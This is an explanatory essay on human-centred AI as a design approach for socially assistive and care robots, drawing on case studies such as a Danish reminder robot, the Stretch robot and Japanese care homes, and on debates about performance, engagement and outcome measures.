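# Human-centred AI as a design stance: what it asks of engineers who build systems that perceive and respond to people

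## What it means to design AI around people

Human-centred AI is an approach to building AI systems that starts from people's values, needs and ways of relating to one another. Engineers who follow it judge a system by what it does for people as well as by how well it performs its task. The approach matters most for machines that sense and respond to people. The clearest example is socially assistive robots, which help people through social interaction, such as coaching or encouragement, and do no physical work.

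Suppose two teams of engineers evaluate the same robot, which reminds its owner to take medicine. One team measures how many spoken words out of a thousand the software transcribes correctly. The other checks whether the owner takes the right pills on the right days and still feels in charge of the routine. The teams could reach opposite verdicts, because a robot that transcribes speech almost perfectly can irritate its owner until they switch it off, while one that mishears every tenth word may still do its owner a lot of good.

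*Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) compared three levels of user control in a prototype that recognises a medicine, issues reminders and logs each dose. In the first version, the user confirmed each result before the system logged it. In the second, the system logged the dose at once and offered an undo button. In the third, it handled recognition and logging alone, with no routine undo. The 53 participants found the fully automatic version less of an interruption, but rated it lower on autonomy, trust, transparency, dignity and satisfaction. The recognition process was the same in all three versions, so it cannot explain the different ratings. The study only collected opinions of a prototype over three set tasks, so it does not show whether the choice of version would affect how much of their medicine people take.

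### Performance, engagement and outcome

Three measures are easy to confuse. Task performance is how well the machine does what its builders specified, such as playing a reminder at nine o'clock. Engagement is how much attention and participation a person gives the machine. Outcome is the change in the person's life that the machine is meant to bring about.

A case from a Danish residential home for people with brain injuries shows the difference between all three. *When a notification at the right time is not enough* (Rehm and Krummheuer, 2024) describes a resident, Ida, whose short-term memory is impaired. Over 17 workshops, Ida, the care staff and the researchers designed a green-faced robot to prepare her for coming appointments. Ida fed it a picture card for each appointment, pressed one of its teeth to choose the weekday and moved a lever to set the time. The robot used music as the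 reminder because Ida loves music, and in the workshops she smiled and sang along. The day after the team installed the robot in her flat, the staff rang to say they had unplugged it. The robot had worked well and played its music before physiotherapy, but Ida seemingly could not remember why music was playing, and she became too agitated to go.

Task performance was fine and engagement in the workshops had been high, but the user still missed an appointment. One person's experience on one day proves nothing about reminder robots in general. It does show that a team can't use task performance or engagement as a substitute for measuring the outcome, even when it has consulted the user at every step.

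### Three claims under one name

The phrase "human-centred AI" covers three separate claims, and each needs its own kind of support.

One claim, about values, is that designers should find out what matters to the people a system affects and let that determine what the system does. This is primarily a moral commitment, but it also takes practical work, and methods such as value sensitive design exist to turn values into technical requirements. A pill dispenser with a confirm button could satisfy this claim without any sensors to observe people.

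Another claim is that a machine that deals with people should perceive them well, including their speech, gestures and perhaps their mood. Engineers can test how well it does this by comparing the software's estimates with an independent standard. Accepting this claim about perception doesn't guarantee good intentions. A shop that reads customers' faces to sell them more has accepted it while ignoring the claim about values.

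The last and most contestable claim is that social engagement is part of the function of some machines. A coach, for example, cannot coach people who don't listen. *Socially Assistive Robots* (Mataric, 2017) bases the whole field on this claim, describing how people readily ascribe intention and personality to robots, which use the resulting engagement to motivate and coach them. Maja Matarić, a roboticist at the University of Southern California, explained the reasoning in *Personalizing Interactions*, an interview in Communications of the ACM. In her view, taking medicine is hard because it reminds people that they are unwell, not because they forget it, and rehabilitation exercises are hard because they are boring, repetitive and often stigmatising. If she is right, a more punctual alarm would not address the main difficulty. But the idea that the right sort of engagement leads to better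 outcomes is a causal hypothesis, and testing it requires comparing people who get the engaging machine with people who get something else.

### Where the idea comes from

The oldest of four sources is human-centred design, a practice from the study of human-computer interaction. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, traces it to the personal-computer boom of the 1980s, when manufacturers built mainly for experts and often neglected everyone else. The practice now has an international standard, ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), reviewed and confirmed in 2025. A team following the standard starts from an explicit understanding of users, tasks and surroundings, involves users throughout, bases design decisions on evaluation with users, and repeats the process. The standard defines usability as the extent to which specified users can reach specified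 goals "with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction" in a specified context.

The standard uses "human" instead of "user" to include other people with a stake in the system. For a medicine robot, these could include the daughter who receives the alerts and the nurse who refills the tray. The standard's own examples, though, are products such as vending machines, office software and digital television, which mostly respond only when someone presses a button.

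Machines that read their users' feelings have a separate origin. In *Affective Computing*, Picard (1997) defined a field of computing that "relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotions". The definition covers software that recognises emotion, expresses it or (in Picard's own inverted commas) "has" it. It also includes machines that deliberately influence how someone feels, which goes beyond measuring emotion. Picard cited findings from neuroscience and psychology that emotion plays a part in perception and rational decisions, whereas engineers at the time tended to treat it as the opposite of sound reasoning. Picard also argued that a machine needs emotional skills to communicate naturally with people. In a later article with the same title, Picard (2010) recalled that the idea had once seemed ludicrous.

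*Defining Socially Assistive Robotics* (Feil-Seifer and Matarić, 2005) defines the field as the overlap of assistive robotics and socially interactive robotics. Assistive robotics had mostly meant physical help for people with disabilities, while socially interactive robotics studied interaction for its own sake. A socially assistive robot interacts closely with a person to give assistance and achieve measurable progress in convalescence, rehabilitation or learning. The paper's leading example is a stroke therapy in which a therapist reminds and coaches the patient to keep using the weakened limb, without needing to touch it.

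Ida's case bears out a warning in the same short paper. A robot may prompt a patient properly and the patient may still not do the task. It may appeal to a user without achieving a measurable outcome, or achieve one without appealing to the user. Feil-Seifer and Matarić also asked whether an ordinary computer or handheld organiser would work as well as a robot, and left the question open.

The fourth source is the programme that adopted the name "human-centred AI" from about 2020. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a grid on which a system can have both high automation and high human control, a shift from emulating people to empowering them, and a governance scheme that runs from software teams through managers to industry-wide certification. Shneiderman (2021), in *Human-Centered AI*, restated the aim as empowering people rather than replacing them.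 This programme is in tension with social robotics, because Shneiderman wants designers to describe machines as tools rather than teammates, while a social robot depends on people treating it as more than a tool.

### How researchers define it now

Definitions from 2025 and 2026 mostly follow Shneiderman's. Xu defines human-centred AI as AI developed for and with people, to augment and empower them rather than harm or replace them. *Introducing Human-Centeredness in AI-Assisted Lexicography* (2026) names human flourishing as the central aim and insists on preserving human control. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) measures progress by how far AI empowers human action, not by how closely it resembles human thinking. These last two works concern dictionaries and technical vocabularies, which suggests how widely the term has spread.

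The most systematic attempt is *Understanding Human-Centred AI* (Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou, 2025), which reviews the literature and sorts the findings into purposes, values and properties. The purposes are augmentation, AI autonomy and automation; the values are ethics, safety and performance; and the properties are oversight, comprehension and integrity. Although human-centred AI is against replacing people, a dispenser that sorts pills unaided can presumably still qualify, so long as people can oversee it and the automation serves something they value.

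Xu quotes a definition by Desolda and colleagues that is closer to engineering. Under this definition, users take part in design, development and evaluation, and the system should improve their performance and satisfaction in specified tasks. The wording about specified users, goals and contexts closely follows the ISO definition of usability.

Not everyone agrees that the term "human-centred" distinguishes some AI from the rest. Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, collects statements from academics, IBM and the European Union and finds four themes: enhancing human skills without displacing them, building in values such as transparency, taking human behaviour as the benchmark, and studying AI systems with psychological methods. The third theme conflicts with the view that likeness to human thinking is irrelevant. Guest's deeper objection is that all AI involves people,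 because it always takes over some part of human cognitive labour and often hides the workers who make it function. On this account, all AI is human-centred, and the useful question is whether a given use enhances, replaces or displaces what people can do. For example, an adult who can already add loses no skill by using a pocket calculator, but a child who relies on one may never learn to add.

The calculator example is useful to robot builders because the same reminder might support one owner's memory and let another's habits lapse. It is an effective objection to using "human-centred" to mean only that people are involved, but a weaker one to a definition that judges systems by their effect on people, because Guest's categories also judge them that way.

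A more practical complaint is that work on defining human-centred AI is ahead of work on putting it into practice. *Framing the Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Concepts and Methods* (2025), a review of three research databases, started from 1,035 records and found 14 qualifying studies. Eight of the 14 described their design method, and none allowed a comparison between methods. The reviewers called current principles vague and hard to implement, and noted that the field partly overlaps with ordinary human-centred design. Their search ended in October 2023, so the review misses later work.

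Nearly all of these definitions concern values and control, with little about perceiving people and less about engagement. For those, engineers have to return to affective computing and social robotics. Matarić uses the term in that sense in the abstract of a 2026 ICLR talk, *The Challenges of Human-Centered AI and Robotics*, where human-centred robotics means modelling a user over weeks or months, interpreting behaviour as it happens, and adapting to changing needs. Matarić also complains that investors in humanoid robots treat human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots deal with each other, as an afterthought.

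### The loop between machine and person

Systems that perceive and respond to people all repeat the same cycle. Sensors register something about the person, software interprets it and chooses an action, and the machine carries out that action. The sensors then register the person's reaction, which starts the next cycle.

*Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) describes a simulated case that shows how quickly designing around people becomes difficult. A care robot keeps a timer for each resident's medicine and can detect, with good accuracy, whether the resident has taken it. When the timer runs out, the robot reminds the resident, who snoozes the reminder once and then acknowledges it. However, the robot detects that the resident has not taken the medicine. It could do nothing more, which respects the resident's choice but is somewhat worse for their health, or it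 could remind them again, which still leaves them free to decide.

Each stage of the cycle can go wrong separately. At the sensing stage, the time of day is often not enough information. *Designing Robots for Families* (2026) cites earlier research that found time-based reminders inadequate and argued for using more of the context. At the interpreting stage, a system may mistake access to a medicine for swallowing it, as You and Zhou note. At the action stage, the system can vary how much help it gives. *Assist-As-Needed* (2025), on a medication robot for dementia care, describes prompts that range from a general reminder to step-by-step guidance. The person's reaction also needs interpreting. A resident who presses "acknowledge" and leaves the pill on the table may be refusing it, may have been distracted, or may simply want the noise to stop.

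That last stage separates this work from recognising objects. If a program labels a cup as a bowl, the cup stays the same, but when a machine responds to a person, its output changes the state it is measuring. The person's next state depends on their current state, the machine's action and much else. The sensors detect neither state directly, only signs of it such as a voice or a posture.

Picard gives the example of a colleague who keeps you waiting for an important engagement, so that you are furious by the time she appears. You may lash out if she looks carefree, but if she looks harried and sorry, you may feel relief and ask what happened. Her expression changes how you behave, even though the delay is the same. A robot's tone of voice or posture might have a similar effect, whether or not its designers intended it.

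Surroundings also affected how Ida responded to the music. Rehm and Krummheuer reviewed their workshop videos and saw that researchers and carers had told Ida what was going to happen, waited for the music with her and laughed when it came. In her flat she had none of that, and she reacted in the opposite way even though the robot did much the same thing. No test of the loudspeaker or the timer would have caught this. The workshops didn't catch it either, because the people running them were unknowingly doing part of the reminding.

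An engineer's thousand hours of recordings show how people behave with the version of the robot used in them. If the robot's manner changes, some of that behaviour will change too. People also adapt on purpose. Matarić told Communications of the ACM that early users surprised the researchers by trying to cheat or trick the robot. A robot meant to count completed exercises may, after a while, count whatever movement its user has found will register as an exercise.

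AI systems can also act without being instructed. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, contrasts older machines, which respond passively to instructions, with AI systems that monitor a user's physical, mental and emotional state and start an action themselves. Xu acknowledges that current systems do this only in part, but even a limited version raises the question of when to leave the user alone.

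### Five robots

Five machines recur in the research on these questions. PARO is a furry robotic seal that responds to touch and sound. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) tested it with people with dementia in group homes. NAO is a knee-high programmable humanoid that researchers often use with autistic children and in classrooms. Blossom began in Guy Hoffman's laboratory at Cornell University, and Matarić's group turned it into a 3D-printed kit that costs about $230 to build and has a sewn or crocheted skin. ElliQ is a tabletop device that starts conversations with older people, many of whom live alone. Moxie is a talking robot that its maker sold as a way for children to practise social and emotional skills.

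## The case for designing this way, and the case against

Engineers have to decide whether to design around people before they write any requirements. Designing this way is expensive because, in a hospital for example, somebody must interview nurses, watch a ward at night and throw away prototypes that worked. In *AI Designed With Humans in Mind*, a mostly friendly review of Shneiderman's book, Taylor (2022), who designs hospital robots, complains that the approach needs software engineers, designers, policymakers and business leaders, and time for them to get to know one another, and that not every organisation has these. Advocates therefore have to show that a team that skips this work is likely to build the wrong thing.

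### A capable robot that nobody wants

Matarić gave the main argument for designing this way in her ICLR talk. She thinks more than 25 years of research in human-robot interaction contradict investors' assumption that a humanoid robot able to walk and handle objects will also be useful and welcome. Her argument rests on two premises: that people accept or refuse a machine for reasons other than how well it does its job, and that engineers cannot work out those reasons from the specification.

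Some recent support comes from Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*. They asked 200 American adults about twelve imagined services, such as a robot that notices when an elderly parent has fallen, and told them to assume that the machine performed at least as well as an average human. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants rated their gladness that a service existed for others an average of 0.20 higher than their willingness to seek it out themselves, and the gap appeared for all twelve services. Willingness ranged from 0.71 for a chatbot that reports falls to 0.43 for a remotely operated robot that suggests a break from work.

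Assumed competence was the same throughout, so it can't explain these differences. But the gap probably overstates people's reluctance, because someone whose parents are young and healthy doesn't need a fall alarm, even if they like the idea. Almost three quarters of the participants had also never used a robot. The variation between services is more informative, since it suggests that competence alone doesn't make people want a service.

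Investors have also put substantial money into the opposite approach. At a conference, the roboticist and former OpenAI employee Pieter Abbeel described a funding model that he said OpenAI had pioneered, in which a company builds nothing for users in the near future and expects that a sufficiently capable product will "commercialize itself" (Stanford HAI, 2025).

ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes Stretch, a wheeled robot in New Hampshire that prompts Brian Marquis, who has dementia, to exercise, eat lunch and drink water. Momotaz Begum's laboratory, which runs the project, had asked focus groups of older adults in memory care units what sort of robot they would like at home. Many preferred something like a pet, and the common remark about Stretch was that it looked like a coat hanger. Begum says her team learned over time that "the look doesn't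 matter". If she is right, people can come to accept a useful robot despite a bad first impression, and a team that simply followed its focus groups would have built the wrong one.

That is one household and one developer's opinion. Nor did capability really come first in this case. The project in the couple's home began when Marquis's wife, Brenda, who could not find enough home care workers, sent an email asking about robotic dogs. The laboratory started from her problem and disregarded her proposed solution. Andrea Thomaz, whose company makes hospital robots, told the Stanford HAI conference that her biggest competitor was whatever people already do without robots. Engineers need to know what that is to tell whether a new machine improves on it.

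### When the person has to do the work

The Stretch robot rolls into the living room, asks Brian Marquis whether he wants to exercise and, when he says yes, plays a workout video on its screen. Any benefit comes from the exercise he then does himself, whereas a lifting robot can move someone who contributes nothing to the effort.

The same applies to teaching, as the example of the child with the calculator showed. Guest makes a related contrast between a saw, which leaves the carpenter plenty to do, and a chatbot, whose user contributes little beyond the prompt and so loses a chance to learn. When the benefit depends on a person's own effort, a machine succeeds if it gets the person to make that effort, even if it does very little else, and fails if it takes over, even if it gets the sums right. The specification should therefore cover motivation as well as speech recognition and battery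 life.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that someone must motivate a person to the claim that a robot should do it. Gulf Today's *AI is coming for our aging parents ready or not* (2026) describes an exercise class in a Japanese care facility led by Pepper, a humanoid robot that its maker, SoftBank, has since discontinued. A human handler stood next to Pepper doing the same movements, so the residents may have been following either of them. A facility that has to provide the handler anyway could have held the class without the robot. The argument is a reason for engineers to take motivation seriously, but it can't show that a robot would motivate people better than a phone call or a neighbour.

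### Measures that are easy to collect

Developers tend to improve what they can count, and a user's rating is much easier to collect than a change in the user's life. But such ratings can be misleading. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI systems and human experts tried to change people's minds on British policy questions in text conversations, and the participants then rated their partners. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with the feeling of having learned a lot as accurate claims were. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with participants' suspicion that their partner had lied or made things up. These results suggest that if developers tuned a tutoring robot to make pupils say they had learned a lot, accuracy would do little to raise its ratings.

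A defender of convenient measures can answer that all measures are stand-ins, as exam marks are for understanding and a count of pills taken is for health. The better ones also take longer to give results, and a team that updates its software every week can't wait six months to learn whether the last update helped. This is a fair point, and engineers will go on using ratings and minutes of conversation, but they should check from time to time that these still move in the same direction as the outcome.

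### What the label would forbid

The easiest complaint against human-centred AI is that any product can claim the name. *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?* (2025) collects the attributes that make up human-centredness, among them human values, human factors, empathy, trust and support for human decisions. Its definition of one attribute, "human-centric design", already includes values, needs, ethics, transparency and trust. Almost any company could claim several of these attributes for its product. Specialists haven't settled the matter either. Rogers, Churchill and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centred AI or AI-Enabled HCI?*, put the question in their title to a panel at the main annual conference on human-computer interaction.

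The complaint succeeds against the label alone. A stance that guides design has to rule something out, so an engineer should ask what it would forbid. One answer comes from Guest's categories, which count displacing human ability as harmful. A machine does this when its users lose skills or when it hides the people whose labour makes it work. By that standard, a robot that reads every difficult word aloud to a child learning to read is a bad design, but the same robot may be a good one for an adult with failing sight. Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor at MIT, told the Stanford HAI conference more bluntly that a robot must not undermine human agency. He expects people to reject robots that intervene unnecessarily.

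Applying either rule takes judgement, and two engineers could disagree about whether a third reminder undermines someone's agency. But both rules can give a team a reason not to build a system, which a list of admirable attributes cannot. A team that calls its work human-centred can test that claim by writing down, before building anything, a result that would make it change or abandon the design.

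### Whether general models make special design a waste

Another objection is that general-purpose language models become more socially skilled as their developers make them larger and better, without any help from social roboticists. A laboratory that spends three years crafting a robot's conversation may find that a newly released general model does it better.

Hackenburg and colleagues supply the best evidence for this. In four preregistered experiments, comprising 18,978 conversations, AI systems and humans tried to persuade 6,923 people. The AI systems were general models such as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did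 and 5.9 points further than the canvassers did.

In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a chat about another topic, while talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Participants also found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to.

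Better general models might reduce people's reluctance to use such machines. In the survey by Mathur and colleagues, 63.5% of participants agreed that current AI agents have social intelligence, and those who agreed more strongly were more willing to use the imagined services. This is only a correlation, and enthusiasts may give higher ratings to everything. Still, a team starting work on a companion robot today would need a good reason to write its dialogue by hand.

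Persuasion isn't necessarily a benefit. The participants who gave away more of their bonus helped the charity but had slightly less money themselves. Whether that was good for them depends on what they cared about, which the experiment wasn't designed to measure. A general model can persuade, but people still have to decide how to use that ability. Here, the researchers chose the goal and told the models which strategy to use. Someone else could use the same ability to sell an older person a subscription they don't need.

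The models that beat the debaters wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. An average AI conversation contained about 37 checkable claims. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, this fell to about 12, and the model only tied with debaters who had had extra coaching. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Spoken aloud, 294 words take about two minutes, which is long for an everyday exchange with a robot, such as one about whether someone is going for a walk. A talking robot would therefore lose much of the advantage, but even matching a coached champion debater would make it more persuasive than most robots need to be.

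The persuasion also faded: when the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. The human persuaders did no better, and these were single conversations, whereas a coach can talk to someone every morning. But recovering from a stroke takes months of exercises, and one successful conversation is little evidence that a patient will keep them up.

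### Empowering people or imitating them

The next objection is itself human-centred. Shneiderman prefers tools to teammates and recommends appliances and remotely operated devices. He argues that these machines support people's confidence in their own abilities and make it clear who is responsible for what. Someone who accepts this argument could object to most social robots.

Taylor reports Shneiderman's practical argument against the assumption, held by many researchers in human-robot interaction, that a robot with the right shape, size and manner will work as a social partner. Honda's humanoid Asimo was a hit at trade shows but had trouble with basic practical tasks, while thermostats, robot vacuum cleaners and Google's shared documents succeeded without resembling people. Taylor's own opening example of people losing control is the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019,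 which killed 346 people. An automatic system with a faulty sensor kept pushing the nose down, and the pilots did not know how to override it.

Some roboticists agree with part of this. Brooks told the Stanford HAI conference that people will reject a robot whose appearance doesn't match its abilities, and that this is a particular problem for humanoids because they look as if they can do anything a person can. Wendy Ju of Cornell Tech, whose team builds robotic footstools and rubbish bins, said the focus on human form holds the whole field back.

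Taylor replies that computers can be partners as well as tools, and that some jobs need a body. Taylor's example is the Da Vinci surgical system, which works through smaller incisions than a surgeon's hands could. This is an odd example because a surgeon controls the Da Vinci throughout, so it is very nearly the tele-operated device that Shneiderman recommends.

Coaching is a stronger counterexample, because an exercise video helps only if someone starts it, and a man with dementia may never do so. A machine that comes to him and asks if he wants to exercise is already more than an appliance. Yet Stretch does this with a yes-or-no question, a screen and a pair of cartoon eyes, so taking the initiative doesn't require much imitation of a person. Seen this way, the two sides disagree about how much social behaviour a particular job needs, and engineers can test that. They could start with the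 least human version that gets the person moving and add a personality only if it improves the result. Whether a lifelike manner deceives people is a separate dispute, which would remain even if the personality improved the result.

### The user, the activity and everyone else

Don Norman had long argued for designing around users, but he attacked the idea in *Human-Centered Design Considered Harmful* (Interactions, 2005). He wrote that designers should study the activity more than the person. He uses "activity" to mean a set of related tasks. For example, replying to one email is a task within the activity of getting through the day's correspondence.

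His evidence is a list of things that succeeded without user studies, including cars, kitchen utensils and musical instruments. The violin takes years to learn, often injures its players and would fail any usability review. He thinks people put up with this because the instrument makes sense once they understand what it is for. They adapt to good tools, although human-centred designers insist that the tool should adapt to them.

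Norman adds three specific harms. A product that fits one group closely may suit everyone else less well. People change as they gain experience, so a design that suits them at first will later stop suiting them. A company that grants every request ends up with a cluttered product. Passengers kept flying with Southwest Airlines even though it ignored their two most common complaints, about the lack of reserved seats and of baggage transfers to other airlines. It ignored them because cheap, reliable flights depended on turning the planes round quickly.

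The historical argument is weaker than it looks. Norman himself says that violins and kitchen knives improved over generations as makers responded to what customers told them. This is a slow form of user testing, and we don't see the instruments that nobody could play. A care home resident can't wait generations for improvements or spend years learning to use a reminder. Norman also concedes that good human-centred design avoids failures, even if it seldom produces greatness, and avoiding failures is a large part of looking after frail people.

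Norman's point about activities is harder to dismiss. The designers of Ida's reminder robot knew her well, but overlooked how much other people were doing to make the reminder work. In a later clarification, *HCD harmful?*, Norman denied that he had renounced his earlier work. He complained that human-centred design had narrowed to examining one screen at a time, and so ignored interruptions and vague goals. He advised designers to concentrate on what people do when something goes wrong. For a medicine robot, that would mean studying what residents do when the pharmacy has changed the colour of their pills, or when they have a visitor and don't want to discuss their medicine.

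Later critics widen the complaint from activities to society. A Stanford HCI lecture, *What is HAI*, describes using AI to measure stress, belonging and productivity, along with privacy studies that people choose to join, then calls all this "only user-centered". *Making sense of the 'Human' in human-centered AI* (2025) draws on Hannah Arendt's philosophy to argue that human life is essentially political and that writing on human-centred AI should take this into account. For example, spending a care budget on machines affects residents, staff and taxpayers together, so interviewing individual users cannot settle whether to do it.

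The ISO standard deals with some of this by counting other affected people as well as users, but the list doesn't tell an engineer what to do when those people disagree. In *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, Hundt (2024) discusses Ito, a resident with dementia who became very attached to the robotic seal PARO. She wanted to eat with it and take it to her room, and she spoke to people less often. Some staff thought the seal was good for her, while others worried that it was helping her retreat into a world of her own.

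Hundt, a robotics researcher, objects that the account of Ito's case never properly considers her point of view. Ito may have found the seal soothing, or it may have given her an excuse to leave a room that was too noisy. A focus on the activity, here the social life of the home, might lead the staff to take away something that one person valued for good reasons. Norman's warning is useful but can be taken too far. Human-centred design obliges the staff to try to find out why Ito wants the seal before they decide whether she keeps it, but it doesn't dictate their decision.

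### Robots in a short-staffed care home

The most damaging objection is based on the anthropologist James Wright's fieldwork in a Japanese care home he calls Sakura, where Ito lived. Japan is short of care workers, and one estimate puts the shortfall at 570,000 by 2040. The government has paid for the development and purchase of robots to help. On Wright's evidence, it is responding to a staffing problem with devices that can leave staff with more to do.

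Wright (2019) spent seven months at Sakura, a care home with 37 care staff and 80 residents whose average age was 89. The home was trying out PARO, the humanoid Pepper and a lifting robot called Hug. The robots raised costs, took skill out of parts of the work and added tasks, because staff had to move, clean, store and update them. Hundt notes that a carer had to fetch Hug before it could lift anyone, and that it was too big for some rooms and corridors and caused traffic jams. Wright also interviewed managers and staff at other homes that had bought robots, and found substantial evidence that people had largely stopped using them within a few months.

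In an interview with Danely in *Relatives and Robots*, Wright says that over 80% of the carers had back pain, yet they rejected Hug, a lifting robot, perhaps more firmly than any other robot. They wanted to care with their own hands, and one said that the machine moved residents "like a piece of luggage". It also left less room for the jokes and gossip that carers and residents shared during a lift. Wright thinks the engineers had treated care as a sequence of physical and verbal steps, which he calls "algorithmic care", and had hardly met the people who would use their machines.

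Defenders of care robots can say that Wright's findings are out of date. Gulf Today points out that he did most of his fieldwork before the recent advances in AI. That is a reasonable defence of Pepper, whose conversation would now be far better, but better AI would not help a machine that is too wide for the corridor.

Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026) give a better reply in *Robots and labor in the service sector*, using a 2017 survey of 857 Japanese nursing homes, about a quarter of which had robots. Similar shares of homes with robots (31%) and without them (33%) reported trouble keeping staff. But homes in difficulty may be more likely to buy robots, which would hide any benefit. The researchers therefore compared homes using differences in how many robots per home each prefecture planned to subsidise, which they argue were unrelated to staffing. They estimate that having a robot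 cut the chance of reporting a retention problem by 26 percentage points and increased the number of care workers by 28%.

The extra staff were all on non-regular contracts, which are flexible, often part-time and carry fewer benefits. The survey used another convenient measure, the number of staff, and didn't record their hours. Stanford University's *How robots are easing Japan's elder care worker shortage* (2026) presents the result as a boost to employment, but Eggleston and colleagues themselves acknowledge that homes may have replaced one full-time worker with two part-timers, leaving the amount of care unchanged. The whole estimate also depends on the assumption about subsidies, because the plain comparison gives a much smaller one.

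The two studies mostly concern different machines. In the survey, 14.9% of homes had monitoring robots, which tell staff when someone has fallen or left their bed, and only 2.8% had robots for communication. A benefit from bed sensors doesn't show that Pepper was worth having. Both studies do cover lifting robots. In a separate poll by the same researchers, 88% of managers agreed that lifting robots that workers don't wear, such as Hug, reduce the physical burden. Sakura's carers could have agreed with that and still refused to use one, because they objected to how it treated the residents.

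Care homes can use both machines and people. Vogt and Koenig observe that many Japanese facilities combine several remedies, including recruits from abroad and robotic devices. Wright doesn't oppose technology. The carers at Sakura used tablets for their records, and the home later adopted robot vacuum cleaners because nobody wanted to clean the floors. He asks that users take part at every stage, from design to disposal. His fieldwork is therefore strongest as a criticism of teams that choose a robot first and consult people afterwards. It is also a criticism of human-centred design if its designers never conclude that a home would be better off without a robot. Hundt argues that any serious study should assess such alternatives.

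### One decision, made twice

Suppose a home like Sakura asks an engineer to help protect its carers' backs. An engineer who considers only task performance will specify the weight to lift, the time per transfer and the strain on the carer's spine. A machine like Hug does well on all three, and the next version will be narrower and faster.

An engineer who designs around people keeps those requirements and spends some days watching transfers. The carers talk to the residents as they lift them, and think of holding someone as a form of respect. That counts against a machine that takes over the holding. But four carers in five are in pain, so something still has to change. A better candidate is a harness that the carer wears, which takes some of the load while the carer's hands stay on the resident. Sakura's carers might dislike the harness too, so the engineer would borrow a couple for a month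 before the home bought any.

The decision was different because a transfer mattered to people in a way the specification left out, and because the engineer could discover this by watching. This discovery would have come too late to do much good if the home had already bought a fleet of lifting robots. If the home had asked for clean floors instead, both engineers would probably have chosen the same vacuum cleaner, because the carers were glad to be rid of that job.

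## Finding out what people need and writing it into requirements

The engineer who watched carers lift residents learned that holding someone can be a form of respect. To guide the design of a harness, that finding has to become a requirement, which is a statement about the system that a tester can find to be true or false. One requirement might be that both of the carer's hands stay on the resident throughout a transfer.

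The team usually starts by naming everyone the system will affect. It then observes the places where these people live or work, separates what they want from what they need, designs with them, and writes requirements that it can check. Most teams repeat these steps because a prototype tends to reveal people and problems that nobody had listed.

### Naming everyone and watching the setting

Value sensitive design, a method that the computer scientist Batya Friedman and colleagues have been developing since the 1980s, distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use a system or its output, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by the system without using it. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning give the example of computerised medical records. Designers often built these for insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses, and paid too little attention to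 patients' privacy. If a care robot has a camera, its indirect stakeholders include a roommate, a visiting grandchild and a repairman.

Bystanders may care about things that users don't notice. In one project that Friedman and colleagues describe, researchers gave office workers a large screen with a live view of a public plaza, to see whether it would do them as much good as a window. The people crossing the plaza didn't know they were on the screen, so the researchers surveyed 750 of them and interviewed 30. More women than men were worried about their privacy, whether the picture went to a nearby office or to Tokyo. The original experiment measured the office workers' heart rates and creativity, so it would not have revealed this.

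Observation takes longer than a survey. Schneider, Silvera-Tawil and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive robots for healthcare and participation*, summarise a project by Gebellí and Ros, who spent ten months designing a robot inside the healthcare centre that would use it to patrol and monitor rooms for patient safety. Working with staff on rough prototypes, they identified five types of user, and finished with a two-month deployment. In the same collection, Oliva and colleagues used a quicker method, consulting speech therapists through an online group for four weeks. This suits busy professionals but only collects what they say. Friedman and colleagues advise comparing what people say with what they do, since an interview could not have revealed the help that Ida's carers gave her without realising it.

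### What people want, need and get

In her ICLR talk, Matarić distinguishes between what people want from machines, what they need and what they are getting. A man recovering from a stroke may want his robot to leave him alone but need to exercise his weak arm, and the robot he gets may remind him so often that he unplugs it. An interview can reveal what he wants. Finding out what he needs also takes a therapist's knowledge and time spent watching him at home, and only a test can establish what he gets.

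The distinction is useful but risky, because anyone who wants to overrule a user can call their own preference the user's "need". Matarić told the Stanford HAI conference that if a machine solves someone's problem, "they will find motivation to accept the technology". This is more plausible when the person agrees that they have the problem. If the stroke patient doesn't agree, the team should at least record who says he has the problem and on what evidence.

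People around the same robot also need different things from it. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) reports that older people often put agency, independence and dignity first, even at some risk to themselves, while care staff emphasise safety, reliability and efficiency. Relatives want reassurance. These needs conflict when, for example, a resident likes to walk to the garden alone, a nurse wants an alert when she does, and her son wants to see her on his phone. The paper recommends making such conflicts explicit and justifying each compromise by the task, the risk and the burden it places on people. A team that averages the three requests might build an alert that annoys the resident and reaches the nurse too late.

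### Designing with people before choosing the robot

In participatory design, the people a system affects help make the design decisions. Consultation becomes a token exercise when developers have already made the important ones. *Facilitating the Emergence of Assistive Robots to Support Frailty* (2025) cites a criticism from the City4Age project, which developed a co-design toolkit for work with older people. The criticism is that co-design often begins only after developers have built or chosen the robot. They then have a detailed solution to a problem they have hardly defined. An older person who joins at that stage can choose the robot's colour, but it is too late to suggest that a handrail would be more useful.

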